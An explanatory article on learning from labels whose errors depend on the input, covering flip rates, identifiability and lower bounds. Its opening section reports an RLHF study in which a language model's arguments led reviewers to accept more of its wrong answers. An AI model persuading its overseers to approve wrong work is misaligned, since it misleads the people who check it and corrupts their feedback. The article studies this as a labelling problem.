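# Recovering true labels when labelling errors depend on the input

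## True labels, observed labels and the models that connect them

Errors in the labels that a machine-learning system learns from are usually called label noise. A supervised learner takes inputs paired with labels (a photograph with the word "dog", an answer with the verdict "correct") and fits a rule that predicts the label from the input. The labels often come from people working quickly, web pages or other software, and some are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupt. The theory goes back at least to 1988, when Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed labels that flip at a constant rate. These errors are fairly harmless because they are equally likely on every input. Errors are harder to deal with when they are concentrated on particular inputs,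 such as wrong answers that look right.

People who mark answers as correct or incorrect can make errors that depend on the answer they are shown. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to check a language model's answers to questions about long passages. Each reviewer saw the question, the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Three to five other people had already established the correct answer without a time limit, so the researchers could count the reviewers' mistakes. They tested the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs approved by people or by a model trained on their judgements. On questions the model got wrong both times, reviewers accepted 41.0% of its answers before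 RLHF and 65.1% after.

Each question offered only two options, so both versions defended the same wrong answer on those questions. The reviewers did not know which version they were reading. The arguments differed, and the error rate changed by 24 points. In a similar test on computer programs, with ten students who had ten minutes per program, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

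### The true label, the noisy label and the flip rates

X is the input, which in the reviewing case is everything on the reviewer's screen. The true label Y is the correct class of the input, which is +1 if the model's answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Instead of Y, the learner observes the noisy label Ỹ, which is the reviewer's verdict and may differ from Y. Four probabilities describe the situation at a given input x.

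- The clean posterior, η(x) = P(Y = +1 | X = x), is the probability that the true label is positive.
- The noisy posterior, η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = +1 | X = x), is the probability that the observed label is positive.
- The flip rate for positives, ρ₊(x) = P(Ỹ = −1 | Y = +1, X = x), is the probability that a true positive receives the wrong label.
- The flip rate for negatives, ρ₋(x) = P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = −1, X = x), is the same for a true negative.

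The goal may be to estimate η(x) itself or only the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable true class at each input. It predicts +1 where η(x) is above one half and −1 where it is below. No rule based on x alone makes fewer mistakes on average.

The two flip rates can differ widely. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports counts for an automatic grader that accepts only exact matches to a reference. The grader rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones, so its average ρ₊ was 0.42 and its average ρ₋ was zero. A looser grader, which looks for the reference inside the answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. With only 26 wrong answers, the estimates of ρ₋ are rough. A flip rate can also vary widely between inputs. The exact-match grader's false rejections came from paraphrases, incomplete lists and partly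 wrong references, but it always accepts a correct answer that repeats a correct reference word for word. Its ρ₊(x) is therefore close to 1 on some inputs and 0 on others, and very few inputs have a rate near the average of 0.42.

Flip rates also depend on who does the labelling and what information they have. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found 13 cases in which five AI markers all gave full marks but the human reference mark was zero. When the markers had the official solutions, the number fell to two. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting an AI's suggested data entries, and found that those with a more negative attitude to AI left fewer errors uncorrected but changed more entries that were already right. In the notation above, with Y = +1 for a correct suggestion, their ρ₋ was lower and their ρ₊ higher. A flip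 rate estimated with one group of reviewers may not apply to another, even on identical inputs.

### The equation linking the two posteriors

A positive noisy label can arise in two ways: the true label is positive and survives, or the true label is negative and flips. Adding the probabilities of the two routes gives

η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = +1, X = x) · P(Y = +1 | X = x) + P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = −1, X = x) · P(Y = −1 | X = x)

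and, in the shorter notation,

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) η(x) + ρ₋(x) (1 − η(x)).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove this for flip rates that vary in any way with the input. The proof uses only the law of total probability.

For example, suppose the learner records only the topic and length of each answer, and 60% of the answers with a particular record x are correct. Reviewers reject 10% of the correct answers with this record and accept 40% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 such answers, 600 are correct, and reviewers accept 540 of these; 400 are wrong, and reviewers accept 160. Reviewers therefore accept 700 answers, which matches the formula, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. A learner that treats the verdicts as true labels overstates the share of correct answers by ten percentage points.

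Collecting the terms in η(x) turns the equation into η̃(x) = ρ₋(x) + (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) η(x). At fixed flip rates this is a straight line, which runs from ρ₋(x) when η(x) = 0 up to 1 − ρ₊(x) when η(x) = 1. Solving for the clean posterior gives

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ₋(x)) / (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)).

In the example, the correction gives (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.60. It requires both flip rates at x and a nonzero denominator. If the flip rates add up to 1, η̃(x) equals ρ₋(x) whatever the true label probability is, so the observed label carries no information about the true one. Menon and colleagues therefore assume that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 at every input, and most of the literature makes a similar assumption. This still allows one flip rate to exceed one half. For example, ρ₋(x) can be 0.65 if ρ₊(x) is below 0.35.

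With more than two classes, a transition matrix T(x) replaces the two flip rates. Its entry T_ij(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x) is the probability that an input of true class i receives label j, so each row belongs to one true class and sums to 1. The equation becomes P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ T_ij(x) P(Y = i | x). For two classes, the determinant of T(x) is the denominator above, 1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x), so requiring T(x) to be invertible extends to many classes the requirement that this denominator be nonzero. Some papers, including *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), use columns for the true classes instead, so formulas from different papers may need transposing.

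### Noise models, from uniform to general

The equation holds for any flip rates, and a noise model restricts what those rates can be. Uniform noise has the same flip rate for every input and both classes, as when a clerk occasionally hits the wrong key. Class-conditional noise has one constant rate for each class. For example, reviewers might pass 40% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, with every wrong answer equally likely to pass.

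Label-symmetric instance-dependent noise lets the flip rate vary with the input but keeps it equal for the two classes. Blur in photographs is a plausible source. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) points out that people are more likely to mislabel a blurred image than a clear one, and blur might raise the flip rate about equally for both classes. General instance-dependent noise also lets the flip rate differ between the classes. The table lists the four models and the names that three papers give them.

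| Model | Flip rates | Menon and colleagues | Im and Grigas | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ρ₊(x) = ρ₋(x) = ρ | symmetric (SLN) | random classification (RCN) | symmetric |
| Class-conditional | constants ρ₊ and ρ₋ | class-conditional (CCN) | class-conditional (CCN) | asymmetric |
| Label-symmetric instance-dependent | ρ₊(x) = ρ₋(x) = f(x) | instance-dependent (IDN) | purely instance-dependent (PIN) | no name |
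| General instance-dependent | ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) both free | instance- and label-dependent (ILN) | instance and label dependent (ILN) | instance-dependent |

Uniform noise is a special case of each of the other models. It is the only case shared by the class-conditional and label-symmetric models, because the error rate depends only on the class in the first and only on the input in the second.

The phrase "instance-dependent noise" names two different models. Menon and colleagues use it for the label-symmetric model. Song and colleagues use it for the general model, as do *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) and Cheng, Liu and colleagues in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022). Menon and colleagues prove that under the label-symmetric model, with f(x) below one half, the noisy labels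 and the true labels have the same Bayes classifier. This can fail under the general model. If η(x) = 0.4, ρ₊(x) = 0 and ρ₋(x) = 0.4, the noisy posterior is 0.64, so the more common observed label at x is positive although the more common true label is negative.

Judgements of answers seem to fit the general model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models that were checking compliance work. Some of these language models rejected correct work more often when it came with an elaborate account of the procedure behind it, but they did not miss more errors. A feature of the input therefore raised ρ₊ and left ρ₋ roughly unchanged, which neither the class-conditional nor the label-symmetric model allows. Much of the literature still assumes constant rates. In September 2026, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*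 still described class-conditional noise as the standard assumption, and defended it as effective in practice even where the noise may change across inputs. The assumption is attractive partly because it leaves less to estimate. With K classes, the class-conditional model has K² constants to estimate, while the general model has K² functions on a space that, for images, may have tens of thousands of dimensions or more.

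### Identifiability and estimation

Unlimited data with one noisy label per example would determine η̃(x) exactly, but nothing more about the labels. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes its value uniquely. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) defines this formally. Let θ consist of the transition matrix T(x) and the clean posterior at x, and let P_θ be the distribution of observations that θ implies. Then θ is identifiable if P_θ ≠ P_θ′ whenever θ ≠ θ′, meaning that no two values of θ imply the same distribution. The paper gives an example of two values that do. In the first, η(x) = 1 and both flip rates are 0.3. In the second, η(x) = 0.7, ρ₊(x) = 0.1 and ρ₋(x) = 0.233. Both imply that 70% of the observed labels at x are positive.

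The only difference their definition allows between accounts is in the names of the classes. Swapping the names of the true positive and negative classes changes η(x) to 1 − η(x) and changes the flip rates to match, but leaves the observed data the same. With two classes, the assumption that the flip rates add up to less than 1 already rules out this swap, because the rates after the swap add up to more than 1.

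Identifiability depends on the kind of observation and on the quantity being estimated. The joint distribution of three independent labels per input may distinguish between two models that a single label per input cannot, whereas collecting more inputs with one label each only makes the estimate of η̃(x) more precise. Data that do not determine η(x) may still determine which class is more probable.

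Estimation concerns what can be learned from a finite sample. If 70 out of 100 answers with the record x carry the verdict "correct", each from a single review, the standard error of the estimate of η̃(x) is about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 answers and the same proportion, it is about 0.46. The larger sample improves only the estimate of the noisy posterior, η̃(x). Liu and colleagues separate estimation from identification by treating the noisy posterior as known.

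Im and Grigas bound the error of a learner that picks, from some class of rules, the rule that best fits the noisy labels. With high probability, its error on the true labels exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most 3Cρ + 4G(n), where ρ bounds the sum of the flip rates, C depends on the loss function (it is 1 when the loss counts mistakes) and n is the sample size. G(n) shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The term 3Cρ does not depend on n. This upper bound is loose, since the fixed term is already 0.3 when C = 1 and ρ = 0.1, but Im and Grigas also prove a lower bound proportional to the noise level. Some excess error therefore remains, however large the sample, for any method that has only the noisy labels and no stronger assumptions.

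### Settled truth and ambiguous truth

For some inputs the true label is certain. A program either passes all its tests or does not, so if x contains the whole program and the tests, η(x) is 0 or 1. Other inputs, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, are ambiguous even to a perfect judge, and η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Menon and colleagues allow for both, and use the word "noise" only for the uncertainty that the labelling process adds. η(x) can also take an intermediate value because x omits relevant information about the input. In the worked case each answer was either correct or wrong, and η(x) was 0.6 only because x recorded just the topic and length.

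When each input has only one possible true label, the equation simplifies to η̃(x) = 1 − ρ₊(x) for a correct answer and η̃(x) = ρ₋(x) for a wrong one. Only one flip rate applies at each input, so the general model can be rewritten as a label-symmetric one by letting f(x) be that rate. If f(x) is below one half at every input, the more common label is always the true one. Reviewers in the RLHF experiment accepted 65.1% of the later model's wrong answers. Sampling error aside, an average that high means that f(x) exceeds one half for at least some wrong answers, which most reviewers would therefore accept.

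If 30% of reviewers dissent, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether they are mistaken about a settled fact or all the reviewers are reporting faithfully on an input where η(x) = 0.7. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes judgements on which human experts are likely to keep disagreeing, such as how relevant one experiment is to deciding whether an AI agent is scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). Such a question might have a definite answer that is very hard to find, or it might have no definite answer.

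The distinction also changes what a transition matrix means. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) starts from the most probable true class at each input, which is fixed given the input, and estimates the probabilities that lead from that class to the noisy label. If η(x) = 0.7 and labellers make no errors, the ordinary transition matrix has a flip rate of 0 at that input, while the matrix that starts from the most probable class has a flip rate of 0.3. The two matrices agree when the input fully determines the true class.

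## Why more noisy labels cannot settle what the true labels are

Suppose reviewers accept 70% of the answers with a particular record x, and there are enough of these answers to make sampling error negligible. The labels then establish that η̃(x) = 0.7. The earlier example from Liu and colleagues shows two ways this could happen with 1,000 answers. In the first, all the answers are correct and reviewers wrongly reject 300. In the second, only 700 are correct, and reviewers accept 630 of them and 70 of the 300 wrong ones.

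The worked case in the previous section, where 60% of the answers were correct, is a third possible explanation for the same 70%. The usual assumption that the flip rates add up to less than 1 rules out none of the three. The equation linking the two posteriors has three unknowns at each input, and collecting more labels does not add a second equation.

Liu and colleagues note an exception for anchor points, inputs that belong to one class with probability 1. If x is known to be an anchor point for the positive class, then η(x) = 1 and ρ₊(x) = 0.3. But the noisy labels alone do not reveal whether x is an anchor point.

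### Every candidate fits

The three accounts are not special. Write q for the observed value of η̃(x), and suppose that q lies strictly between 0 and 1. Take any number η′ from 0 to 1 as a candidate for the clean posterior. Flip rates that reproduce q always exist:

- If η′ ≥ q, set ρ₋(x) = 0 and ρ₊(x) = 1 − q/η′. The true positives that keep their label make up (q/η′) · η′ = q of all the inputs at x, and no negatives flip.
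- If η′ < q, set ρ₊(x) = 0 and ρ₋(x) = (q − η′)/(1 − η′). All the true positives keep their label and contribute η′. The flipped negatives contribute the missing q − η′.

In both cases one flip rate is zero and the other is below 1, so their sum is below 1. The table shows the construction for 1,000 answers with q = 0.7.

| Candidate η′ | ρ₊(x) | ρ₋(x) | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
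|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | none exist | 700 of 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 250 of 250 | 450 of 750 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 500 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 |
| 0.875 | 0.20 | 0 | 700 of 875 | 0 of 125 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 700 of 1,000 | none exist |

An acceptance rate of exactly 0 or 1 does determine η(x). If reviewers accept every answer with the record, some of those answers can be wrong only if ρ₋(x) = 1, which the assumption on the sum rules out, so η(x) must be 1. But no finite sample can confirm that reviewers accept every answer, and at an acceptance rate of 99.9%, every candidate is possible again.

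Under the general model, nothing connects the flip rates at one input with those at another, so the construction can be repeated separately at each input. If η̃(x) is strictly between 0 and 1 everywhere, any function η′(x) is consistent with the data, even one that is near 1 where the true function is near 0. The distribution of a sample of inputs and noisy labels depends only on how often each input occurs and on η̃(x). Every candidate therefore gives any dataset the same probability, so collecting more noisy labels cannot change the odds between two candidates.

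The same holds with more than two classes. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) links any clean posterior to any noisy one by making every row of T(x) equal to the noisy posterior. The label then has the observed distribution whatever the true class is, so it carries no information about the true class. With two classes, the flip rates add up to exactly 1, which the usual assumption forbids. A modified construction avoids this problem by relabelling just enough inputs from the classes that are more common under the candidate clean posterior than among the labels, and leaving the other classes unchanged. If three labels appear with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the candidate (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) fits when 40% of the true members of the second class receive the first label and nothing else changes. The resulting T(x) is invertible whenever every label has positive probability.

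With two classes, the candidate η′ requires wrong labels on at least a fraction |η′ − q| of the inputs at x, and this construction needs no more than that. Preferring η′ = q as the simplest account, because it needs no errors, is an extra assumption that can fail badly. For example, Wen and colleagues' reviewers accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF. If all these wrong answers shared one record, the account with the fewest errors would put η(x) at 0.41 before the training and at 0.651 after it, and the learner would infer a large improvement even though the correct value is 0 both times.

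### Constant flip rates leave a smaller ambiguity

Class-conditional noise allows far fewer candidates for the clean posterior. If the flip rates ρ₊ and ρ₋ are unknown constants, every candidate has the form (η̃(x) − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) and must stay between 0 and 1 at every input. If η̃(x) ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, then ρ₋ can be at most 0.2 and ρ₊ at most 0.1. At an input where η̃(x) = 0.5, the clean posterior must therefore lie between 0.375 and about 0.556, whereas the general model allows anything from 0 to 1.

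Some ambiguity remains all the same. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show this by blending a small share of one class's inputs into the other class. The blended class is a legitimate distribution of inputs, and a change in the assumed noise absorbs the difference, so the observed distributions stay the same. (Their formula uses flip rates as the mixing weights, where it should use the shares of each true class among the inputs with a given noisy label. With those weights the argument works, as long as the blended share is small enough.)

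Zhang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the clean posterior's log-odds between any two true classes are a linear function of known features, as in logistic regression, and that those features are linearly independent. If constant flip rates compress a logistic curve into the range from 0.2 to 0.9, the result is no longer logistic, so the rates can be inferred from its shape. They prove that, under these assumptions, the noisy data determine the noise rates, the class proportions and the clean posterior.

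The proof needs both assumptions. If the flip rates can vary freely with the input, any function could be the clean posterior η(x), including every logistic curve. Restricting η(x) alone therefore leaves every function that meets the restriction as a candidate. To recover η(x), a learner must also assume something about the flip rates or collect something other than one noisy label per input.

### A lower bound that holds at every sample size

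Noisy labels can fail to determine even the Bayes classifier, although many different posteriors lead to the same predictions. Im and Grigas prove this and measure how many mistakes result. They construct two possible worlds that produce identical noisy data but have opposite correct predictions on the same input. Both worlds satisfy the usual assumption, since the flip rates at every input add up to at most ρ, a number below 1.

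There are three inputs, a, b and c. Both worlds have the same flip rates at a and c, which are anchor points with η(a) = 1 and η(c) = 0. The worlds differ only at b. In the positive world, η(b) = 1/(2 − ρ), which is above one half, and a fraction ρ/2 of the true positives flip. In the negative world, η(b) = (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ), which is below one half, and a fraction ρ/2 of the true negatives flip. With ρ = 0.4, the values are as follows.

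| At input b, with ρ = 0.4 | Positive world | Negative world |
|---|---|---|
| Clean posterior η(b) | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Flip rate for positives ρ₊(b) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Flip rate for negatives ρ₋(b) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Noisy posterior η̃(b) | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 | 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5 |
| Better prediction | +1 | −1 |

These are the flip rates that the earlier construction gives for q = 1/2. The noisy posteriors agree at b, and also at a and c, where the two worlds are identical. A sample of noisy labels therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, however large it is. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a survey chapter, describes this kind of argument, the method of induced distributions, as a popular way to prove that learning is impossible.

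Let p be the probability, over random samples, that any given learning method predicts +1 at b. Since the samples look the same in both worlds, p is the same in both. The method makes the wrong choice at b with probability 1 − p in the positive world and p in the negative world, and these add up to 1. At ρ = 0.4, the wrong choice disagrees with the true label in 62.5% of the cases at b and the right choice in 37.5%, so choosing wrongly adds 25 percentage points of error there. In general, it adds ρ/(2 − ρ).

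Im and Grigas give b three quarters of the total probability. At ρ = 0.4, a method's expected excess errors over each world's Bayes classifier then add up to at least 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so in at least one world its expected excess error is at least half that, or about 0.094. A method that always predicts +1 at b does well in one world but badly in the other, and one that tosses a coin at b splits the loss evenly between them.

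The published bound is lower, at ρ/16, or 0.025 here. Im and Grigas derive it from a variant of Fano's inequality, a general tool for problems in which a learner must guess which distribution produced the data. This variant guarantees only that the two probabilities of a wrong choice add up to at least 1/3, although here they add up to 1. They also round ρ/(2 − ρ) down to ρ/2. This gives (3/4) × (ρ/2) × (1/3) = ρ/8 for the two worlds together and ρ/16 for the worse one. The sample size does not appear in the calculation.

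However many noisy labels the learner has, it can only guess which world is correct. With 101 true labels at b, it could take the majority and identify the correct world more than 99% of the time.

### Why anchor points and a clear margin do not help

Under class-conditional noise, anchor points would be enough to recover the clean posterior at b. Suppose 80% of the noisy labels at a are positive and none of those at c are. Every true label at a is positive, so ρ₊(a) = 0.2, and every true label at c is negative, so ρ₋(c) = 0. If the same rates apply at b, then η(b) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the learner correctly chooses the positive world.

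In the negative world, the learner sees the same labels at a, b and c and calculates the same answer, but here it is wrong because the flip rates at b differ from those at the anchor points. An anchor point reveals a flip rate only at its own location, so inferring the rates at other inputs requires an assumption about how they vary.

The margin condition limits how often the clean posterior η(X) is close to one half. It requires that, for every ξ between 0 and 1, the probability that η(X) is within ξ of one half but not equal to it is at most C_α ξ^α, where C_α and α are constants. When values near one half are rare, learning from true labels is easier, because a rough estimate of η(x) is usually enough to choose the right class. In the construction, b is the only uncertain input, and at ρ = 0.4 its clean posterior is 0.125 away from one half. The condition holds with α = 1 and C_α = 6.

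The choice of constants matters more than is apparent from the theorem. As ρ gets smaller, η(b) moves towards one half while b keeps three quarters of the probability, so C_α must grow. At ρ = 0.04, with α = 1, it would have to be about 74. The construction therefore satisfies a margin condition at each noise level, but no single condition holds at all of them. For a given ρ, it is still true that unlimited noisy labels can leave an error that does not shrink, even when the true classes are well separated and both have anchor points.

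### How close ordinary training comes to the limit

Ordinary training treats the noisy labels as if they were true. When the loss counts mistakes, the previous section's upper bound for this method is 3ρ plus a vanishing term. If the class of rules contains the Bayes classifier, the upper and lower bounds are on the same quantity.

With unlimited data, ordinary training gives a rule whose true error rate is at most 2ρ above the lowest in the class. At any input, the noisy label differs from the true one with probability at most ρ, so a fixed rule's error rate on noisy labels is within ρ of its true error rate. The trained rule has the lowest noisy error in the class, so its noisy error is at most that of the truly best rule, which is at most ρ above the best rule's true error. The trained rule's true error is at most another ρ above its noisy error. Im and Grigas make the same kind of comparison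 but allow 1.5ρ for each step, which gives 3ρ.

The lower bound could also be tightened, because its construction uses a flip rate of only ρ/2 at b, although the assumption permits ρ. With the full rate and ρ = 0.4, the clean posterior at b could be 0.833 in one world and 0.167 in the other, with η̃(b) still at one half. The table compares the limits that remain with unlimited data. The last lower bound applies for ρ up to one half.

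| Limit on worst-case excess error | Formula | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published lower bound | ρ/16 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Same two worlds, computed exactly | 3ρ / (8(2 − ρ)) | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| Two worlds with flip rate ρ at b | 3ρ / (8(1 − ρ)) | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Upper bound from the short argument | 2ρ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Published upper bound | 3ρ | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Im and Grigas conclude that ordinary training achieves the optimal excess error, meaning that its worst-case error grows in proportion to ρ and that no method can make it grow more slowly, such as in proportion to ρ². The constants in the published upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 48. At ρ = 0.4 the upper bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The result leaves open whether some other method has half, or even a tenth, of the worst-case error of ordinary training.

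Zhu and colleagues describe Im and Grigas's bounds as matching up to a constant factor, and they narrow the gap by measuring the difficulty of a problem differently. At each input, they compare how far the noisy and clean posteriors are from one half. If the two posteriors are on opposite sides of one half, the input has no usable signal. If they are on the same side, the signal is the noisy distance divided by the clean one. Let ε be the maximum allowed probability of drawing an input whose signal is at or below a chosen threshold. Ordinary training then has an excess error of at most ε plus a vanishing term, if the class of rules contains the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels. No method can guarantee an excess error below (1 − 1/K)ε, where K is the number of classes.

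For two classes the gap is therefore a factor of 2, because a learner who knew which inputs had no usable signal could guess at random there and be right half the time, while ordinary training might be wrong on all of them. In their lower bound, a group of inputs with probability ε always receives the same label, whatever its true class. This requires a flip rate of 1, which Im and Grigas rule out, so the two lower bounds cover different sets of problems. The measure ε also does not reflect how much each mistake raises the overall error. In the three-input construction, b has no signal and ε is 0.75, yet at ρ = 0.4 the wrong prediction at b raises the overall error by only 0.1875.

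### Limits of the worst-case result

The lower bound describes the worst case under the general model. For every method, there is some combination of posteriors and flip rates on which it does badly. The proof does not imply that any particular dataset has such flip rates, or that typical labelling errors come close to the bound.

Im and Grigas write that, without additional assumptions, methods that correct the loss or the labels are unnecessary, but a learner who knows the flip rates should use them. In the previous section's example, where the clean posterior is 0.4 and the noisy one is 0.64, ordinary training predicts the wrong class, and applying the known rates gives the right one.

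The bound no longer applies under assumptions that exclude at least one of the two worlds. The label-symmetric model excludes both, because each has different flip rates for positives and negatives at b. Under that model, if f(x) is below one half, a noisy posterior of exactly one half means that the clean posterior is also one half, so neither prediction is a mistake. A smaller cap on the flip rates narrows the possible clean posteriors to an interval. Different data can also help. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent, informative labels for the same input are enough to identify its flip rates.

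Some evidence suggests that labelling errors in practice can be far from the worst case. Zhu and colleagues examined CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. They fitted one classifier to the true labels and another to the noisy ones, then used both to estimate the posteriors at each image. From these estimates, they conjecture that the most probable noisy class differs from the most probable true class on at most 4% of the images. This figure depends on how well the two classifiers approximate the posteriors, and estimating it required the true labels.

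## Deciding whether the most likely class is enough

Suppose again that reviewers accept 70% of the answers with a record x, and that they misjudge correct and wrong answers at the same unknown rate f(x), which is below one half. The clean posterior η(x) is then (0.7 − f(x)) / (1 − 2f(x)). It equals 0.7 if reviewers make no mistakes, 0.75 if f(x) = 0.1, and 1 if f(x) = 0.3, the highest rate that fits the data. The noisy labels are therefore consistent with any η(x) from 0.7 to 1. All these values are above one half, so "correct" is the more probable true class, and the Bayes classifier can be identifiable even when η is not.

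### A threshold that moves with the flip rates

The equation linking the two posteriors can be rewritten in terms of their distances from one half:

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) (η(x) − ½) + (ρ₋(x) − ρ₊(x)) / 2.

Noise shrinks the distance by the factor 1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x). Under the usual assumption this factor is positive, so the shrinking alone never changes the more probable class. Noise also adds half the difference between the flip rates, which can push the posterior across one half. Setting η(x) = ½ gives the exact condition: η(x) exceeds one half when η̃(x) exceeds

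(1 + ρ₋(x) − ρ₊(x)) / 2.

If the two error rates are equal at x, the threshold on the noisy posterior stays at one half. If reviewers reject 10% of correct answers and accept 40% of wrong ones, the threshold rises to 0.65. Answers that 60% of these reviewers accept are more often wrong than right, since η(x) = (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.4.

Only the difference between the rates matters here. A learner may be unable to estimate either rate but have good reason to think that they differ by at most 0.2. It can then classify every input whose noisy posterior is below 0.4 or above 0.6. Between those values, either class could be the more likely one.

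Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, apply an equivalent correction to class-conditional noise. They take each class's estimated noisy probability, subtract the rate at which the other class receives that label, and pick the class with the larger result. This requires knowing the flip rates. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, allow the rates to vary with the input and estimate them from a small set of examples with both a verified and a noisy label. They estimate η̃(x) from a much larger noisy set. Because errors in the estimated rates move the threshold, Zhu, Zhang and Ren relabel only the inputs that clear it by a safety margin. They send some of the remaining inputs to experts, or give them provisional labels.

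### Equal flip rates preserve the class

Under the label-symmetric model, the last term of the rewritten equation is zero, which leaves η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − ½). When f(x) is below one half, η̃(x) − ½ and η(x) − ½ have the same sign, so the noisy and true labels have the same Bayes classifier.

The equation also shows how much noise reduces the measured effect of a wrong choice. Choosing the less probable class at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the true error rate there, but only (1 − 2f(x)) times as much to the error rate on noisy labels. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess true error is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times its excess noisy error, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate at any input. At ρ_max = 0.4 the factor is 5, so a classifier within one percentage point of the best noisy error is within five points of the best true error. At ρ_max = 0.49 the factor is 50. Because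 the factor is finite in both cases, a method whose excess noisy error shrinks to zero also has an excess true error that shrinks to zero. The general model has no such guarantee, because of the ρ/16 lower bound.

The shared Bayes classifier helps only if the learner can choose a rule close to it. Suppose a rule must make the same prediction for short and long answers. Short answers make up 60% of the total. They are all correct, but reviewers mark 40% of them wrong. Long answers are all wrong, and reviewers always mark them wrong. Always predicting "correct" has a true error rate of 40%, and always predicting "wrong" has a true error rate of 60%. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the error rates are 64% and 36%, so ordinary training picks the worse rule, which always predicts "wrong".

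*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* explains that when labels flip at a constant rate ρ, every rule's noisy error is ρ plus (1 − 2ρ) times its true error, so ranking rules by noisy error also ranks them by true error. When the flip rate varies, Menon and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee for a restricted class of rules. The rule with the lowest noisy error has a true error at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times the lowest in the class. If the class contains a perfect rule, this bound is zero, so the rule with the lowest noisy error is also perfect.

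These guarantees apply to minimising the number of mistakes, which is hard to do directly, so most methods minimise a smoother loss. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed in 2008 that minimising certain convex losses over linear rules can produce a classifier no better than guessing, even under uniform noise. The choice of loss matters less when the set of possible rules is rich enough. Novello and Tonello prove that cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural networks, needs no correction under uniform noise, although earlier papers had described it as not robust.

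### Unequal costs bring the flip rate back

Predicting the more probable class is the best policy only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If publishing a wrong answer is four times as bad as discarding a correct one, publishing is worthwhile only if the clean posterior η(x) exceeds 0.8. Menon and colleagues show that under label-symmetric noise, η(x) exceeds a threshold t when the noisy posterior η̃(x) exceeds t + f(x)(1 − 2t), where f(x) is the flip rate. The threshold on η̃(x) doesn't depend on the flip rate only when t = ½. At t = 0.8, it is 0.8 − 0.6f(x).

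The table applies this to the answers that 70% of reviewers accept.

| Flip rate f(x) | Clean posterior η(x) | More probable class | Noisy threshold for publishing | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | correct | 0.80 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | correct | 0.74 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | correct | 0.68 | yes |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | correct | 0.62 | yes |

The most likely class is the same in every row, but the best decision changes. At f(x) = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1 for publishing and 0.75 for discarding. At f(x) = 0.3, it is 0 for publishing and 1 for discarding. The learner can't determine which row applies from noisy labels, however many it has.

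The same difficulty affects other measures of performance. Balanced error, for instance, is the average of the two classes' error rates, and the rule that minimises it predicts positive when η(x) exceeds the overall share of positives. Constant flip rates leave this rule unchanged, but flip rates that vary with the input generally change it, even when they are equal for the two classes.

### When the noisy labels preserve a ranking

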